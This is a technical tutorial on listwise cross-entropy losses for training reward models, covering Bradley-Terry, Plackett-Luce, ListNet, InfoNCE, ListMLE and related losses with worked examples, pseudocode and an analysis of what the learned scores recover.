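# Listwise cross-entropy losses for training reward models, and what the learned scores recover

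## Reward models, candidate groups and the softmax

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number, the score $s(x,y)$. The score should reflect the response's utility $u(x,y)$, which nobody observes directly and which could be, for example, how good a given judge finds the response. Developers of language models use these scores in two main ways, both listed in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In best-of-N sampling, they sample several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training that uses the score as the reward, the language model generates responses and an optimiser shifts it towards those that score well.

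A listwise loss trains a reward model on groups of responses to the same prompt. It turns the model's scores for each group into probabilities and penalises the model when the response that a person picked has a low probability. How much of the utility the scores recover depends on the labels, where the responses came from and how people actually choose.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained an early reward model for text this way at OpenAI. Among other tasks, they wanted GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters in the version they used, to continue excerpts from books in a positive tone or with vivid physical description. No formula measures either quality. So they sampled four continuations of each excerpt, each 24 tokens (word pieces) long, and had labelers from the data firm Scale AI pick the best of the four.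 Then they fitted the reward model by minimising

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3}e^{s(x,y_i)}}\right],$$

where $b$ is the option that the labeler picked and the average runs over all the recorded choices. (The formula as they print it lacks the minus sign, which a quantity to be minimised needs.) The loss is small when the chosen continuation scores well above the other three. With 5,000 such choices per task, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive tone and 86% of the time for description.

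They showed four options to save the labelers' reading time. A labeler has to read and understand the prompt before judging anything, and four options spread that cost over more responses than two do. (OpenAI's InstructGPT, three years later, went back to training on pairs.)

Ziegler and colleagues tried asking labelers for absolute grades early on and found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. In their experiments on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as grades. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the training loss doesn't need absolute grades, because it only requires the model to order the responses correctly. The book also warns that comparisons are human judgments made under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable people may disagree, and that a labeler may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

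Labelers often disagree. On four-way choices about sentiment and summaries, members of the 2019 team agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the Scale labelers on only 38% of the sentiment choices and 46% of the summary choices. A model of such labels therefore has to treat each choice as partly random.

### From scores to choice probabilities

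The $K$ responses that enter one softmax form a candidate group, $S$. The softmax turns their scores into probabilities:

$$p(i\mid S)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{s_j}}.$$

Exponentiating the scores makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to one. If three candidates A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

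Cross-entropy measures how badly predicted probabilities $p$ fit a target distribution $q$:

$$H(q,p)=-\sum_{i\in S}q_i\log p_i.$$

For a fixed target $q$, the cross-entropy is smallest when $p=q$. A winner label marks only the chosen candidate, so the target puts all its probability on that candidate and the sum reduces to $-\log p_b$, the loss in the four-way case above. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the labeler picks A, 1.41 if B and 2.41 if C.

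With only two candidates, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{s_1}$ leaves a function of the score difference alone. If the scores are utilities, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma(u_1-u_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_1-u_2)}}.$$

Here $\succ$ means that a judge prefers the left response to the right one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If A has utility 2 and B has utility 1, a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.731. Economists have long known the formula as the binary logit, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the usual training of reward models as maximum-likelihood estimation of a choice model, which means picking the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The pairwise loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability.

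Sometimes labelers rank the whole group. The Plackett-Luce model extends the softmax to this case by building the ranking from the top: choose a winner from all $K$ candidates, remove it, choose again from the rest, and so on. For a ranking $\pi$ that puts candidate $\pi(1)$ first,

$$P(\pi\mid S)=\prod_{i=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{u_{\pi(i)}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{u_{\pi(j)}}}.$$

For A, B and C with utilities 2, 1 and 0, the ranking A-B-C has probability $0.665\times0.731=0.486$. The first factor is the probability that A is chosen from all three, and the second is the probability that B is then chosen over C. The reverse ranking C-B-A has probability $0.090\times0.269=0.024$. With two candidates, the product has a single factor and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes in passing that adding the same constant to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only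 the differences between scores are therefore meaningful.

All of these formulas share an assumption. Divide the softmax probability of A by that of B, and the sum in the denominator cancels:

$$\frac{p(A\mid S)}{p(B\mid S)}=e^{s_A-s_B}.$$

Under the softmax, the odds of A over B do not depend on what else is in the group. Choice theorists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the example, the odds are 2.72 to 1 both with C in the group (0.665 against 0.245) and without it (0.731 against 0.269). Real labelers may well behave differently. Suppose C is a reworded copy of B, and the people who would have picked B split evenly between the two versions. A's probability stays at 0.731, B's drops to about 0.134, and the odds of A over B double.

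### Utility plus noise

The softmax is a convenient way to get positive numbers that sum to one, and it also follows exactly from a simple account of how people choose. Suppose that a labeler's impression of candidate $i$ is its utility plus a random error, $U_i=u_i+\varepsilon_i$, and that the labeler picks the candidate with the largest $U_i$. Let the errors be independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail. The chance that a draw falls below $t$ is $F(t)=\exp(-e^{-t})$, and the density is $f(t)=e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$.

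Candidate $i$ wins with an impression of exactly $t$ if its own error equals $t-u_i$ and the error of every other candidate $j$ falls below $t-u_j$. Because the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, and integrating over all values of $t$ gives

$$P(i\text{ wins})=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f(t-u_i)\prod_{j\neq i}F(t-u_j)\,dt.$$

Each factor contains a term of the form $\exp(-e^{-t}e^{u_j})$, so the exponents add up:

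$$P(i\text{ wins})=e^{u_i}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\exp\Big(-e^{-t}\sum_{j\in S}e^{u_j}\Big)\,dt.$$

Now substitute $z=e^{-t}$. The integral becomes $\int_0^\infty \exp(-z\sum_j e^{u_j})\,dz$, which equals $1/\sum_j e^{u_j}$. What is left is $e^{u_i}/\sum_j e^{u_j}$, the softmax.

*When Softmax Fails at the Top* (Erol, Evren and colleagues, 2026) states the result for noise of any scale $\tau$, where the winning probabilities are the softmax of $u_i/\tau$. Utility differences can therefore be recovered from choices only in units of the labeler's noise. If a labeler's utilities were twice as far apart and their errors twice as large, they would make the same choices with the same frequencies.

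The derivation also shows that the softmax relies on three assumptions: the noise is added to utility, has the same spread for every candidate, and is independent between candidates. The reworded copy of B violates the third, because someone who misjudges one version will probably misjudge the other in the same direction.

### ListNet and InfoNCE

The two best-known losses of this form grew up in different fields, and neither began with language models.

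ListNet comes from document retrieval. A search engine has a query and a list of documents, and each document carries a relevance judgment, which may be a human grade or a count of clicks. Earlier methods split the list into pairs and trained a classifier to tell which document of each pair was more relevant. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, objected that ranking is a task about lists, and proposed the whole list as the unit of training. Their loss applies a softmax to the judgments $g_j$ to get a target, applies another to the model's scores to get a prediction, and takes the cross-entropy between them:

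$$L_{\text{ListNet}}=-\sum_{j\in S}\frac{e^{g_j}}{\sum_{k}e^{g_k}}\,\log\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_k}}.$$

Grades of 2, 1 and 0 thus become a target of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Cao and colleagues derived the softmax from a model of complete rankings. Drawing on Luce and Plackett, they first defined a probability for every ordering of the documents, but ten documents have more than 3.6 million orderings. They therefore used the probability that a document comes first, and proved that this "top one" probability is the softmax. In the three-candidate example, the two orderings that put A first, A-B-C and A-C-B, have probabilities of 0.486 and 0.179, which sum to A's softmax probability of 0.665. With two documents per query, their loss is equivalent to the pairwise loss of RankNet, one of the methods they set out to improve on.

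InfoNCE comes from representation learning, where the aim is to turn raw data into useful features without human labels. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, trained networks to recognise what comes next in a sequence. In their speech experiments a network summarised the recording so far in a context vector $c$ and had to pick out the true features of the sound up to 120 milliseconds later from a group of $N$ samples. One sample, the positive, was the real continuation. The other $N-1$, the negatives, came from elsewhere in the same batch of recordings. With $y^+$ for the positive, the loss is

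$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(c,y^+)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(c,y_j)}}\right].$$

Apart from the symbols, this is the loss that OpenAI used for its four continuations, but the data are of a different kind. ListNet starts from an existing list in which every document has a judgment, and compares the model's scores with those judgments. InfoNCE uses no judgments and constructs each group by drawing one positive from the distribution that fits the context and, separately, the negatives from a broader "proposal" distribution. A negative may therefore be as good as the positive, whereas a low grade in ListNet records that a judge found the document less relevant. The source of the negatives also affects what the scores mean, since van den Oord and colleagues show that the optimal score reflects a ratio of the two sampling densities.

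The four-way choices in Ziegler and colleagues' work fall between these cases. As in InfoNCE, the label marks a single winner. But all four continuations came from the same language model, and a person saw all four before choosing, so the other three were compared with the winner and rejected.

### Order, differences and level

The claim that a score "recovers" utility can mean three things, some much stronger than others. Suppose again that the true utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0.

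The weakest form of recovery is that the scores get the order right. Scores of 9, 1 and 0.5 do this, although they greatly exaggerate A's lead. For each prompt, the score is then a monotone transform of the utility, so a response with higher utility always gets a higher score. Order is enough for best-of-N sampling, which only picks the top response to each prompt.

A stronger claim is that the scores get the differences between responses right, so that $s(x,y)=u(x,y)+c(x)$ for some constant $c(x)$, called the prompt offset, that all responses to a prompt share. Scores of 7, 6 and 5 meet this condition. Choice probabilities depend on these differences, which also matter in reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty for drifting from the original language model, and with such a penalty it matters whether one response beats another by 1 point or by 8.

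The strongest claim is that the scores are correct in absolute level, which here means they are exactly 2, 1 and 0. Comparing responses to different prompts, or rejecting every response below a fixed standard, requires at least a common zero point across prompts.

The softmax alone cannot determine that zero point. If every score in a group rises by $c(x)$, the factor $e^{c(x)}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. Scores of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities as scores of 2, 1 and 0 (0.665, 0.245 and 0.090), and therefore the same loss for every possible label. More comparisons of the same kind do not help. The 2019 team normalised its reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 over prompts and sampled responses, but that sets one shift and one scale for the whole model and does not correct the offsets of individual prompts.

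Preference labels already leave out how good the responses are in absolute terms. Lambert observes that the chosen answer in preference data is often not correct, only better than the alternatives, and that sometimes every response in a comparison is wrong. The loss receives the same kind of label whether a labeler picks the best of four bad answers or the best of four excellent ones.

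## Turning labels into a loss

Labelers may pick one winner, rank the whole group, grade every response, or mark each response right or wrong. Each kind of label leads to a different loss, but most of these losses compare predicted probabilities $p$, the softmax of the scores, with a target $q$ built from the label.

### One winner

Suppose four responses to one prompt, A to D, have scores 1.0, 0.5, 0.0 and -0.5, and the labeler picked B. The exponentials of the scores are 2.718, 1.649, 1 and 0.607, which sum to 5.974, so the probabilities are 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102. The loss is the negative log of B's probability, $-\log 0.276=1.287$.

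To see how training changes the scores, write the cross-entropy another way. Because the target sums to one,

$$L=\log\sum_{j\in S}e^{s_j}-\sum_{i\in S}q_i s_i.$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $s_k$ is $e^{s_k}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$, which is $p_k$. The derivative of the second sum is $q_k$. So

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k}=p_k-q_k,$$

predicted probability minus target probability. Gradient descent moves each score against its derivative. It therefore raises the score of any candidate whose predicted probability is below its target and lowers the others.

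With B as the winner, the derivatives are 0.455, -0.724, 0.167 and 0.102. Training raises B's score and lowers the other three, A's the most because A is the highest-scoring rejected response. The derivatives sum to zero for any target because $p$ and $q$ both sum to one. As B's probability approaches one, all four derivatives shrink towards zero and the group has almost no effect on the model.

A low loss also guarantees something about B's position in the ranking. Bruch, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of the Softmax Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, start from the fact that the winner's rank is one plus the number of candidates that score higher. Each of those candidates has $e^{s_i-s_b}>1$, where $b$ is the winner, so

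$$\text{rank}(b)\le\sum_{i\in S}e^{s_i-s_b}=\frac{1}{p_b}.$$

In the example, B is second and $1/0.276$ is 3.6. If the loss on a group is below $\log 2$, or 0.693, the winner's probability is above one half, so the winner must rank first. The converse does not hold, because in a large group the winner can rank first even when its probability is small.

### A full ranking

Suppose instead that the labeler ranks all four responses as B, A, C, D. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, proposed using the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability as the loss, and called the method ListMLE:

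$$L_{\text{ListMLE}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\Big[\log\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{s_{\pi(j)}}-s_{\pi(i)}\Big].$$

Each bracket is a winner loss on a progressively smaller group. The loss is 1.287 for B beating A, C and D, 0.464 for A beating C and D, and 0.474 for C beating D, which totals 2.226.

The gradients add up in the same way. D loses three times, so its derivative is $0.102+0.140+0.378=0.619$, six times what it was under the winner label. A's derivative falls from 0.455 to 0.084, because the gradient from beating C and D offsets most of the gradient from losing to B. A ranking therefore gives the model much more information about the lower half of the group than a winner label does.

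Xia and colleagues point out that this loss is continuous, differentiable and convex in the scores, and that the computation it requires grows linearly with the number of candidates. A program can compute all the denominators in one pass by starting from the bottom of the ranking and keeping a running sum of exponentials.

The main difficulty is labeling. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that rankings carry more information than pairwise comparisons but take annotators more work. A model can do the ranking instead. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) trains a reward model for a simulated agent with feedback from a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text. The items in a group are stretches of the agent's behaviour, and the score of each stretch is the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps.

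### Graded scores and temperature

Now suppose that the labeler grades A to D with 3, 2, 1 and 0. In practice it helps to divide the grades by a temperature $T$ before ListNet's softmax turns them into a target:

$$q_i=\frac{e^{g_i/T}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{g_j/T}}.$$

At $T=1$, the form that Cao and colleagues used, the target is 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. With the same scores as before, the loss is 1.041 and the derivatives are -0.189, 0.039, 0.080 and 0.069. Although the scores are already in the correct order, A's score rises and the other three fall, because the model gives A a probability of 0.455 and the target is 0.644.

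The temperature changes the target a great deal:

| Temperature | Target for A | B | C | D | Derivative for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.002 | -0.410 |
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | -0.189 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.276 | 0.167 | 0.102 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.329 | 0.270 | 0.221 | 0.181 | +0.126 |

A low temperature makes the target close to a winner label, and a high one flattens it towards equal shares. At $T=2$, the divided grades are 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which have the same gaps as the scores, so the target equals the prediction and every derivative is zero. At $T=5$, training lowers the score of the best response. The temperature sets how far apart the scores should end up, and the practitioner must choose it because the grades do not determine it.

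Loss values at different temperatures are not comparable. At $T=2$ the loss is 1.245, higher than the 1.041 at $T=1$, although at $T=2$ the model fits its target perfectly. The loss cannot fall below the entropy of the target, $-\sum_i q_i\log q_i$, and a flatter target has a higher entropy. Subtracting the entropy, or using a separate measure such as accuracy on held-out comparisons, is a better way to compare temperatures.

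Xia and colleagues objected that ListNet's loss for two documents is smallest at one particular score gap and rises again when the model puts the right document further ahead. The loss can then penalise a confident correct ranking more than an incorrect one. ListMLE's loss for two documents always falls as the gap in the right direction grows. The objection is weaker if a 3 is better than a 2 by a known amount, because a model that exaggerates the gap has then made an error. If the grades only give an order, the target's gaps are arbitrary, and ListMLE is the safer choice.

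Labelers can grade pairs too, by recording whether one response is slightly or significantly better. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways to use these grades. One replaces the hard label with a number between 0 and 1, which is a graded target for a group of two. The other adds to the Bradley-Terry model a margin that reflects the strength of the preference.

### Dividing by the sum: RewardNet

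A simpler way to make a target is to divide each grade by the sum of the grades. Grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0 then become 0.5, 0.333, 0.167 and 0. Bruch and colleagues write ListNet's loss with this target.

Dividing each grade by the sum of the grades gives a target that stays the same when every grade is doubled. Adding 100 to every grade makes it almost flat, from 0.254 for A to 0.246 for D. This method also requires non-negative grades and a meaningful zero. The softmax target doesn't change when a constant is added to every grade, but doubling the grades has the same effect as halving the temperature.

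Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, used such a target to train reward models for dialogue systems that carry out tasks like booking tickets. An automatic metric gives one score $S(\tau_i)$ to each finished dialogue $\tau_i$, but a single signal at the end makes reinforcement learning difficult. They wanted a reward for every turn. Their reward model therefore scores each turn, and the dialogue's total $J(\tau_i)$ is the sum over its turns. The loss, RewardNet, compares the totals of $N$ dialogues with the metric:

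$$L_{\text{RewardNet}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{S(\tau_i)}{\sum_k S(\tau_k)}\,\log\frac{\Phi(J(\tau_i))}{\sum_k\Phi(J(\tau_k))}.$$

The function $\Phi$ is either the exponential, which gives the usual softmax, or a power such as the square. With a power, the predictions depend on the ratios of the totals, so multiplying every total by a constant leaves the predictions unchanged, but adding a constant changes them. The loss depends only on the totals, so a comparison of two dialogues cannot show which turn made one better. The model has to learn that from turns that recur across many dialogues.

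Feng and colleagues also adapted ListMLE into RewardMLE, which uses only the order of the metric scores. They suggest that RewardMLE may be more robust when those scores are inaccurate. A metric error that preserves the order changes RewardNet's target but doesn't affect RewardMLE.

### Several right answers

In mathematics and programming, a checker often marks each response in a group right or wrong, and several may be right. Let $P$ be the set of right responses and $N$ the set of wrong ones. There are two common ways to extend the winner loss to groups with several right responses.

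The first keeps every response in the denominator and spreads the target evenly over the right ones:

$$L_{\text{in}}=-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{s_j}}.$$

The second compares each right response with the wrong ones only and leaves the other right responses out of the denominator:

$$L_{\text{out}}=-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\sum_{j\in N}e^{s_j}}.$$

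With one right response the two losses are identical. To see how they differ with two, let A and B both be right and raise A's score to 2.0, leaving the others at 0.5, 0.0 and -0.5. The derivatives are:

| Loss | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other positives kept in | +0.194 | -0.345 | +0.094 | +0.057 |
| Other positives left out | -0.089 | -0.247 | +0.209 | +0.127 |

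A is correct, but the first loss gives it a target of only 0.5, below its predicted probability of 0.694. The gradient therefore lowers A's score and raises B's until the two are equal. The second loss raises both scores. B's rises more because B is less clearly separated from the wrong responses, but no term compares A with B, and the loss never lowers a correct response's score.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) derives the general gradient of the second loss, with the scores divided by a temperature $\tau$. The push on a right response is proportional to one minus its probability against the wrong ones. The ratio of the pushes on two wrong responses $j$ and $k$ is $e^{(s_j-s_k)/\tau}$. C's score is half a point above D's, so at $\tau=1$ the push on C is 1.65 times as large as the push on D. At $\tau=0.1$ the ratio would be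 148, and the push on D would be negligible next to C's.

The choice between the two losses depends on what the score should measure. If it should measure only whether the final answer is correct, two correct responses should get the same score, and the first loss is reasonable. But if one correct solution is clear and the other reaches its answer by luck, the mark doesn't record the difference. The first loss then trains the model to score them equally, whereas the second lets the model learn the difference from other data.

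#### The exact likelihood

The Plackett-Luce model also gives an exact probability for this kind of label, which means only that every right response ranks above every wrong one. To get it, we add up the probabilities of every order in which the right responses can fill the top places. With the original scores and A and B both right, A comes first and B second with probability $0.455\times0.506=0.230$, and B comes first and A second with probability $0.276\times0.629=0.173$. The label has probability 0.404, and the exact loss is 0.906.

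For $k$ right responses, the sum has $k!$ terms. *Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to $2^k$, which still grows too fast, and then proposes a substitute. The substitute is the probability that $k$ independent draws from the softmax produce each right response exactly once, $k!\prod_{i\in P}p_i$. Its negative logarithm is $k\,L_{\text{in}}-\log k!$, which, apart from a constant and a factor of $k$, is the loss that keeps the other right responses in the denominator.

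Zhu and colleagues prove that the substitute loss is never below the exact one, and that the gap is at most

$$(k-1)\log\Big(1+\frac{\sum_{i\in P}e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in N}e^{s_j}}\Big).$$

In the example, the substitute is 1.382, so the gap is 0.475, below the bound of 1.313. The bound tightens when the wrong responses are numerous or have high scores. It loosens as the model gets better at separating right responses from wrong ones, so $L_{\text{in}}$ may be a poor substitute for the exact likelihood late in training. The paper's application is to recommender systems, where the language model is trained directly without a separate reward model, but the bound holds for any set of scores.

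#### The ReNCE comparison

*ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) compared the two losses by training Qwen3-4B, an open language model with four billion parameters, on mathematics problems. For each problem the model generated eight solutions, and a program gave 1 point for a correct answer in the required format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in that format and 0 otherwise. The highest-scoring solutions to each problem counted as positives, so a wrong but properly formatted solution could be a positive if none was correct. All variants left a problem out of the batch if more than half of its solutions were positives.

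On six mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with the other positives left out averaged 62.9%, and the one trained with them kept in averaged 60.6%. Training with a pairwise loss gave an average of 60.2%, whether the loss used a single random pair from each group or all pairs.

A difference of 2.3 points is small compared with the variation in the main experiments, where the standard deviation of the average over four repeated evaluations was between 6.6 and 9.6 points, depending on the method. About half of the difference comes from one benchmark, the 2025 AIME, where the scores were 44.2% and 37.5%. On three of the other five benchmarks, the two losses' scores were within half a point of each other.

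Zhang and Stratos also trained a policy, the language model that generates the responses, rather than a reward model. Their score is a multiple of the log-ratio between a solution's probability under the current model and its probability under the version that generated it. When the first loss lowers the score of a correct solution, the model becomes less likely to produce that solution, which is undesirable. In a reward model, lowering the score only narrows the gap between two correct responses. The experiment is therefore a reason to try leaving the other positives out, but it doesn't establish that doing so gives better reward models.

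### Ties and partial rankings

A labeler who ranks eight responses may tie two of them, or may order the best three and stop. The Plackett-Luce model handles unfinished rankings easily. If only the first $m$ places are known, the sum in ListMLE stops after $m$ terms, and the unranked responses stay in every denominator. In the example, a labeler who ranks only B first and A second gives a loss of $1.287+0.464=1.752$. The shortened sum is exact because the probabilities of all possible orders of the remaining responses add up to one. A label that names only the winner is the case $m=1$.

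This works only if the labeler saw the unranked responses and judged them worse. A response that nobody looked at should not be in the group.

Ties are harder, because ListMLE needs a strict order. Rax's *Ranking Losses*, the documentation of a library for JAX (a Python framework for numerical computing), describes two solutions. One is to break ties at random in its ListMLE function. Over many passes, the tied responses appear in every order, and the average loss is lowest when their scores are equal, so a tie counts as evidence that the responses are equally good.

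The other solution, which Rax calls the unique softmax loss, compares each response only with those that have a strictly lower label:

$$L_{\text{unique}}=-\sum_{i\in S}\text{gain}(g_i)\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\sum_{j:\,g_j<g_i}e^{s_j}}.$$

The gain is a weight the user can set to make highly graded responses count for more. With right/wrong marks and equal weights, this loss equals $L_{\text{out}}$ times the number of right responses. The loss treats a tie as missing information about the order, which suits coarse grades better because many responses with a grade of 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 will differ in quality.

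Zhu and colleagues extend their exact likelihood to several levels by multiplying one factor per level, each the probability that all responses at that level outrank everything below. They then replace each factor with the same approximation as before. If the levels are {A}, {B, C} and {D}, for instance, the first factor is an ordinary winner probability, so only the second needs the approximation.

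### A pairwise loss under a listwise name

The word "listwise" is not a reliable guide to the formula. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematical language models from Alibaba, trained its reward model on about 618,000 problems with six responses each. They marked each response by checking its final answer and dropped the groups in which all six were right or all six wrong. With $k$ right responses, the loss is

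$$L=-\frac{1}{k(6-k)}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j).$$

They describe this as a listwise approach, but every term is the pairwise loss for one right and one wrong response, with no softmax over the group.

The two losses have different gradients. Take A as right and C and D as wrong, with the original scores of 1.0, 0.0 and -0.5. In the pairwise loss, comparing A with C pushes C's score down with a strength of 0.269 before averaging, whatever D's score is. In a softmax over A, C and D, the push on C is 0.231, and it falls to 0.090 if D's score rises to 2.0, because most of the downward push then goes to D. A loss is listwise in the mathematical sense only if the push on one candidate depends on the scores of all the others in this way.

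The Qwen developers score all the responses in a group together, although their loss is pairwise. Three right and three wrong responses form nine pairs of one right and one wrong response. Scoring each pair separately would take 18 passes through the model, but scoring each response once takes six. Any pairwise loss can be computed this way.

### The losses in code

Groups often differ in size, so programs pad them to a common length and use a mask to mark which slots hold real responses. An unmasked padding slot acts as an extra candidate. If its score is 0, the loss in the first example rises from 1.287 to 1.442. Worse, if the padding score is fixed at 0 in every group, training can lower the loss just by raising all the real scores.

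Exponentials cause another problem. In 32-bit arithmetic $e^{s}$ overflows when $s$ exceeds about 88. Since a constant shift cancels in the softmax, the usual remedy is to subtract the largest score $m$ first:

$$\log\sum_j e^{s_j}=m+\log\sum_j e^{s_j-m}.$$

The largest exponent is then 0, and the sum lies between 1 and $K$. The following pseudocode handles one group.

```python
def lse(s, mask):                      # stable log-sum-exp
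    s = where(mask, s, -1e9)           # padding contributes exp(-1e9) = 0
    m = max(s)
    return m + log(sum(exp(s - m)))

def softmax_loss(s, q, mask):          # q sums to 1 and is 0 on padding
    return lse(s, mask) - sum(q * s)

def graded_target(g, mask, T):         # ListNet target with temperature
    z = where(mask, g / T, -1e9)
    return exp(z - lse(z, mask))

def listmle_loss(s, ranked, mask):     # ranked: known places, best first
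    left, loss = copy(mask), 0
    for i in ranked:
        loss += lse(s, left) - s[i]
        left[i] = False
    return loss

def positives_left_out(s, pos, neg):   # pos, neg: boolean masks
    terms = [lse(s, neg | one_hot(i)) - s[i] for i in where_true(pos)]
    return mean(terms)
```

For a single winner, `q` is 1 at the winner and 0 elsewhere. For several right answers with the positives kept in, `q` is the vector of marks divided by its sum. The division fails if no response is right, so those groups have to be removed before training. The constant -1e9 is too large in magnitude for 16-bit floating-point numbers, and computing the loss in 32 bits is safer even when the rest of the model runs at lower precision. The ListMLE loop recomputes each denominator because it is written for clarity rather than speed.

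A library's default treatment of labels is worth checking. Rax's softmax loss, for example, uses labels unchanged unless the user supplies a function to convert them. Grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0 are then equivalent to targets of 0.5, 0.333, 0.167 and 0 with the loss multiplied by 6, the sum of the grades, so groups with high grades get more weight than groups with low ones. Rax's documentation also includes an example that can be used to test an implementation, in which scores of 2, 1 and 3 with the first item as the winner give a loss of 1.4076.

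## What the minimum of the loss recovers

The population minimiser is the set of scores a reward model would learn if it had unlimited labels and were flexible enough to reach the lowest possible average loss. We can infer less about utility from these scores when we make weaker assumptions about how people choose.

### One group, many labels

Take one prompt and one fixed group, and let $q_i$ be the probability that a labeler drawn at random picks candidate $i$. Averaged over labelers, the loss is the cross-entropy between $q$ and the softmax probabilities $p$, and it splits into two parts:

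$$H(q,p)=-\sum_{i\in S}q_i\log q_i+\sum_{i\in S}q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The first part is the entropy of the labels, which the scores cannot change. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $p$ is from $q$ that is never negative and equals zero only when the two are the same. At the minimum, therefore, $p=q$. Taking logarithms of the softmax gives

$$s_i=\log q_i+c,$$

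where $c$ is any constant. If labelers pick A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the scores are -0.69, -1.20, -1.90 and -3.00, up to a common shift. This result needs no model of choice at all.

With fixed graded labels, the target is the softmax of $g_i/T$, and the same argument gives $s_i=g_i/T+c$.

If labelers give different grades, the scores become the logarithm of the average target, which can order candidates differently from the average grade. Suppose one labeler grades A 5 and B 0, and two others grade A 1 and B 3. A has the higher average grade, 2.33 against 2. But at $T=1$ the three targets for A are 0.993, 0.119 and 0.119, which average 0.411, so the fit puts B above A by 0.36. The softmax flattens out at large gaps, so the first labeler's five-point preference for A counts for much less than 2.5 times another labeler's two-point preference for B.

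### One score for every group

A reward model gives a response the same score in every group, so the scores have to fit all groups at once. An exact fit requires

$$s_A-s_B=\log\frac{P(A\mid S)}{P(B\mid S)}$$

in every group $S$ that contains both A and B. The left side doesn't depend on $S$, so the right side cannot either. That is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The Plackett-Luce model has this property. If choices follow it, setting every score equal to the utility makes the KL divergence zero in all groups simultaneously, and the average loss can go no lower. Any other minimiser must also make every divergence zero, so it must have the same score differences within each group. These differences then chain across groups. If A and B appear in one group and B and C in another, the gaps A-B and B-C are both fixed, and so is A-C. The result is

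$$s(x,y)=u(x,y)+c(x),$$

provided that the groups overlap enough to link all the responses to a prompt. If the responses fall into two sets that never appear in the same group, each set has a constant of its own. With noise of scale $\tau$, the scores equal $u/\tau$ plus the prompt offset.

The same holds for full rankings, because ListMLE is a sum of winner losses on shrinking groups and utility minimises each of them. It also holds for rank-breaking, which splits a ranking into pairs. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, prove that under the Plackett-Luce model the loss over all pairs has the same population minimiser as the loss over the whole ranking. This is because the chance that item A ranks above item B in a Plackett-Luce ranking is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability.

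Groups of any size, like pairs, cannot reveal an absolute level of reward, because the prompt offset cancels. Han and Xu therefore have to impose the condition that the utilities sum to zero before they can estimate anything. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is mistaken when it argues that pairwise models learn only differences in reward whereas listwise models "learn absolute reward scale".

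Han and Xu show that, with finite data, the estimate exists, is unique and has a maximum error that shrinks to zero as the number of items $n$ grows, provided that utilities and group sizes are bounded and there are enough comparisons. For random groups of equal size, slightly more than $(\log n)^3$ groups per item is enough.

In preference data for reward models, each response typically appears in a single comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public leaderboard that has more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models. With so few comparisons per response, a response's score has to come mostly from what the network has learned about similar responses.

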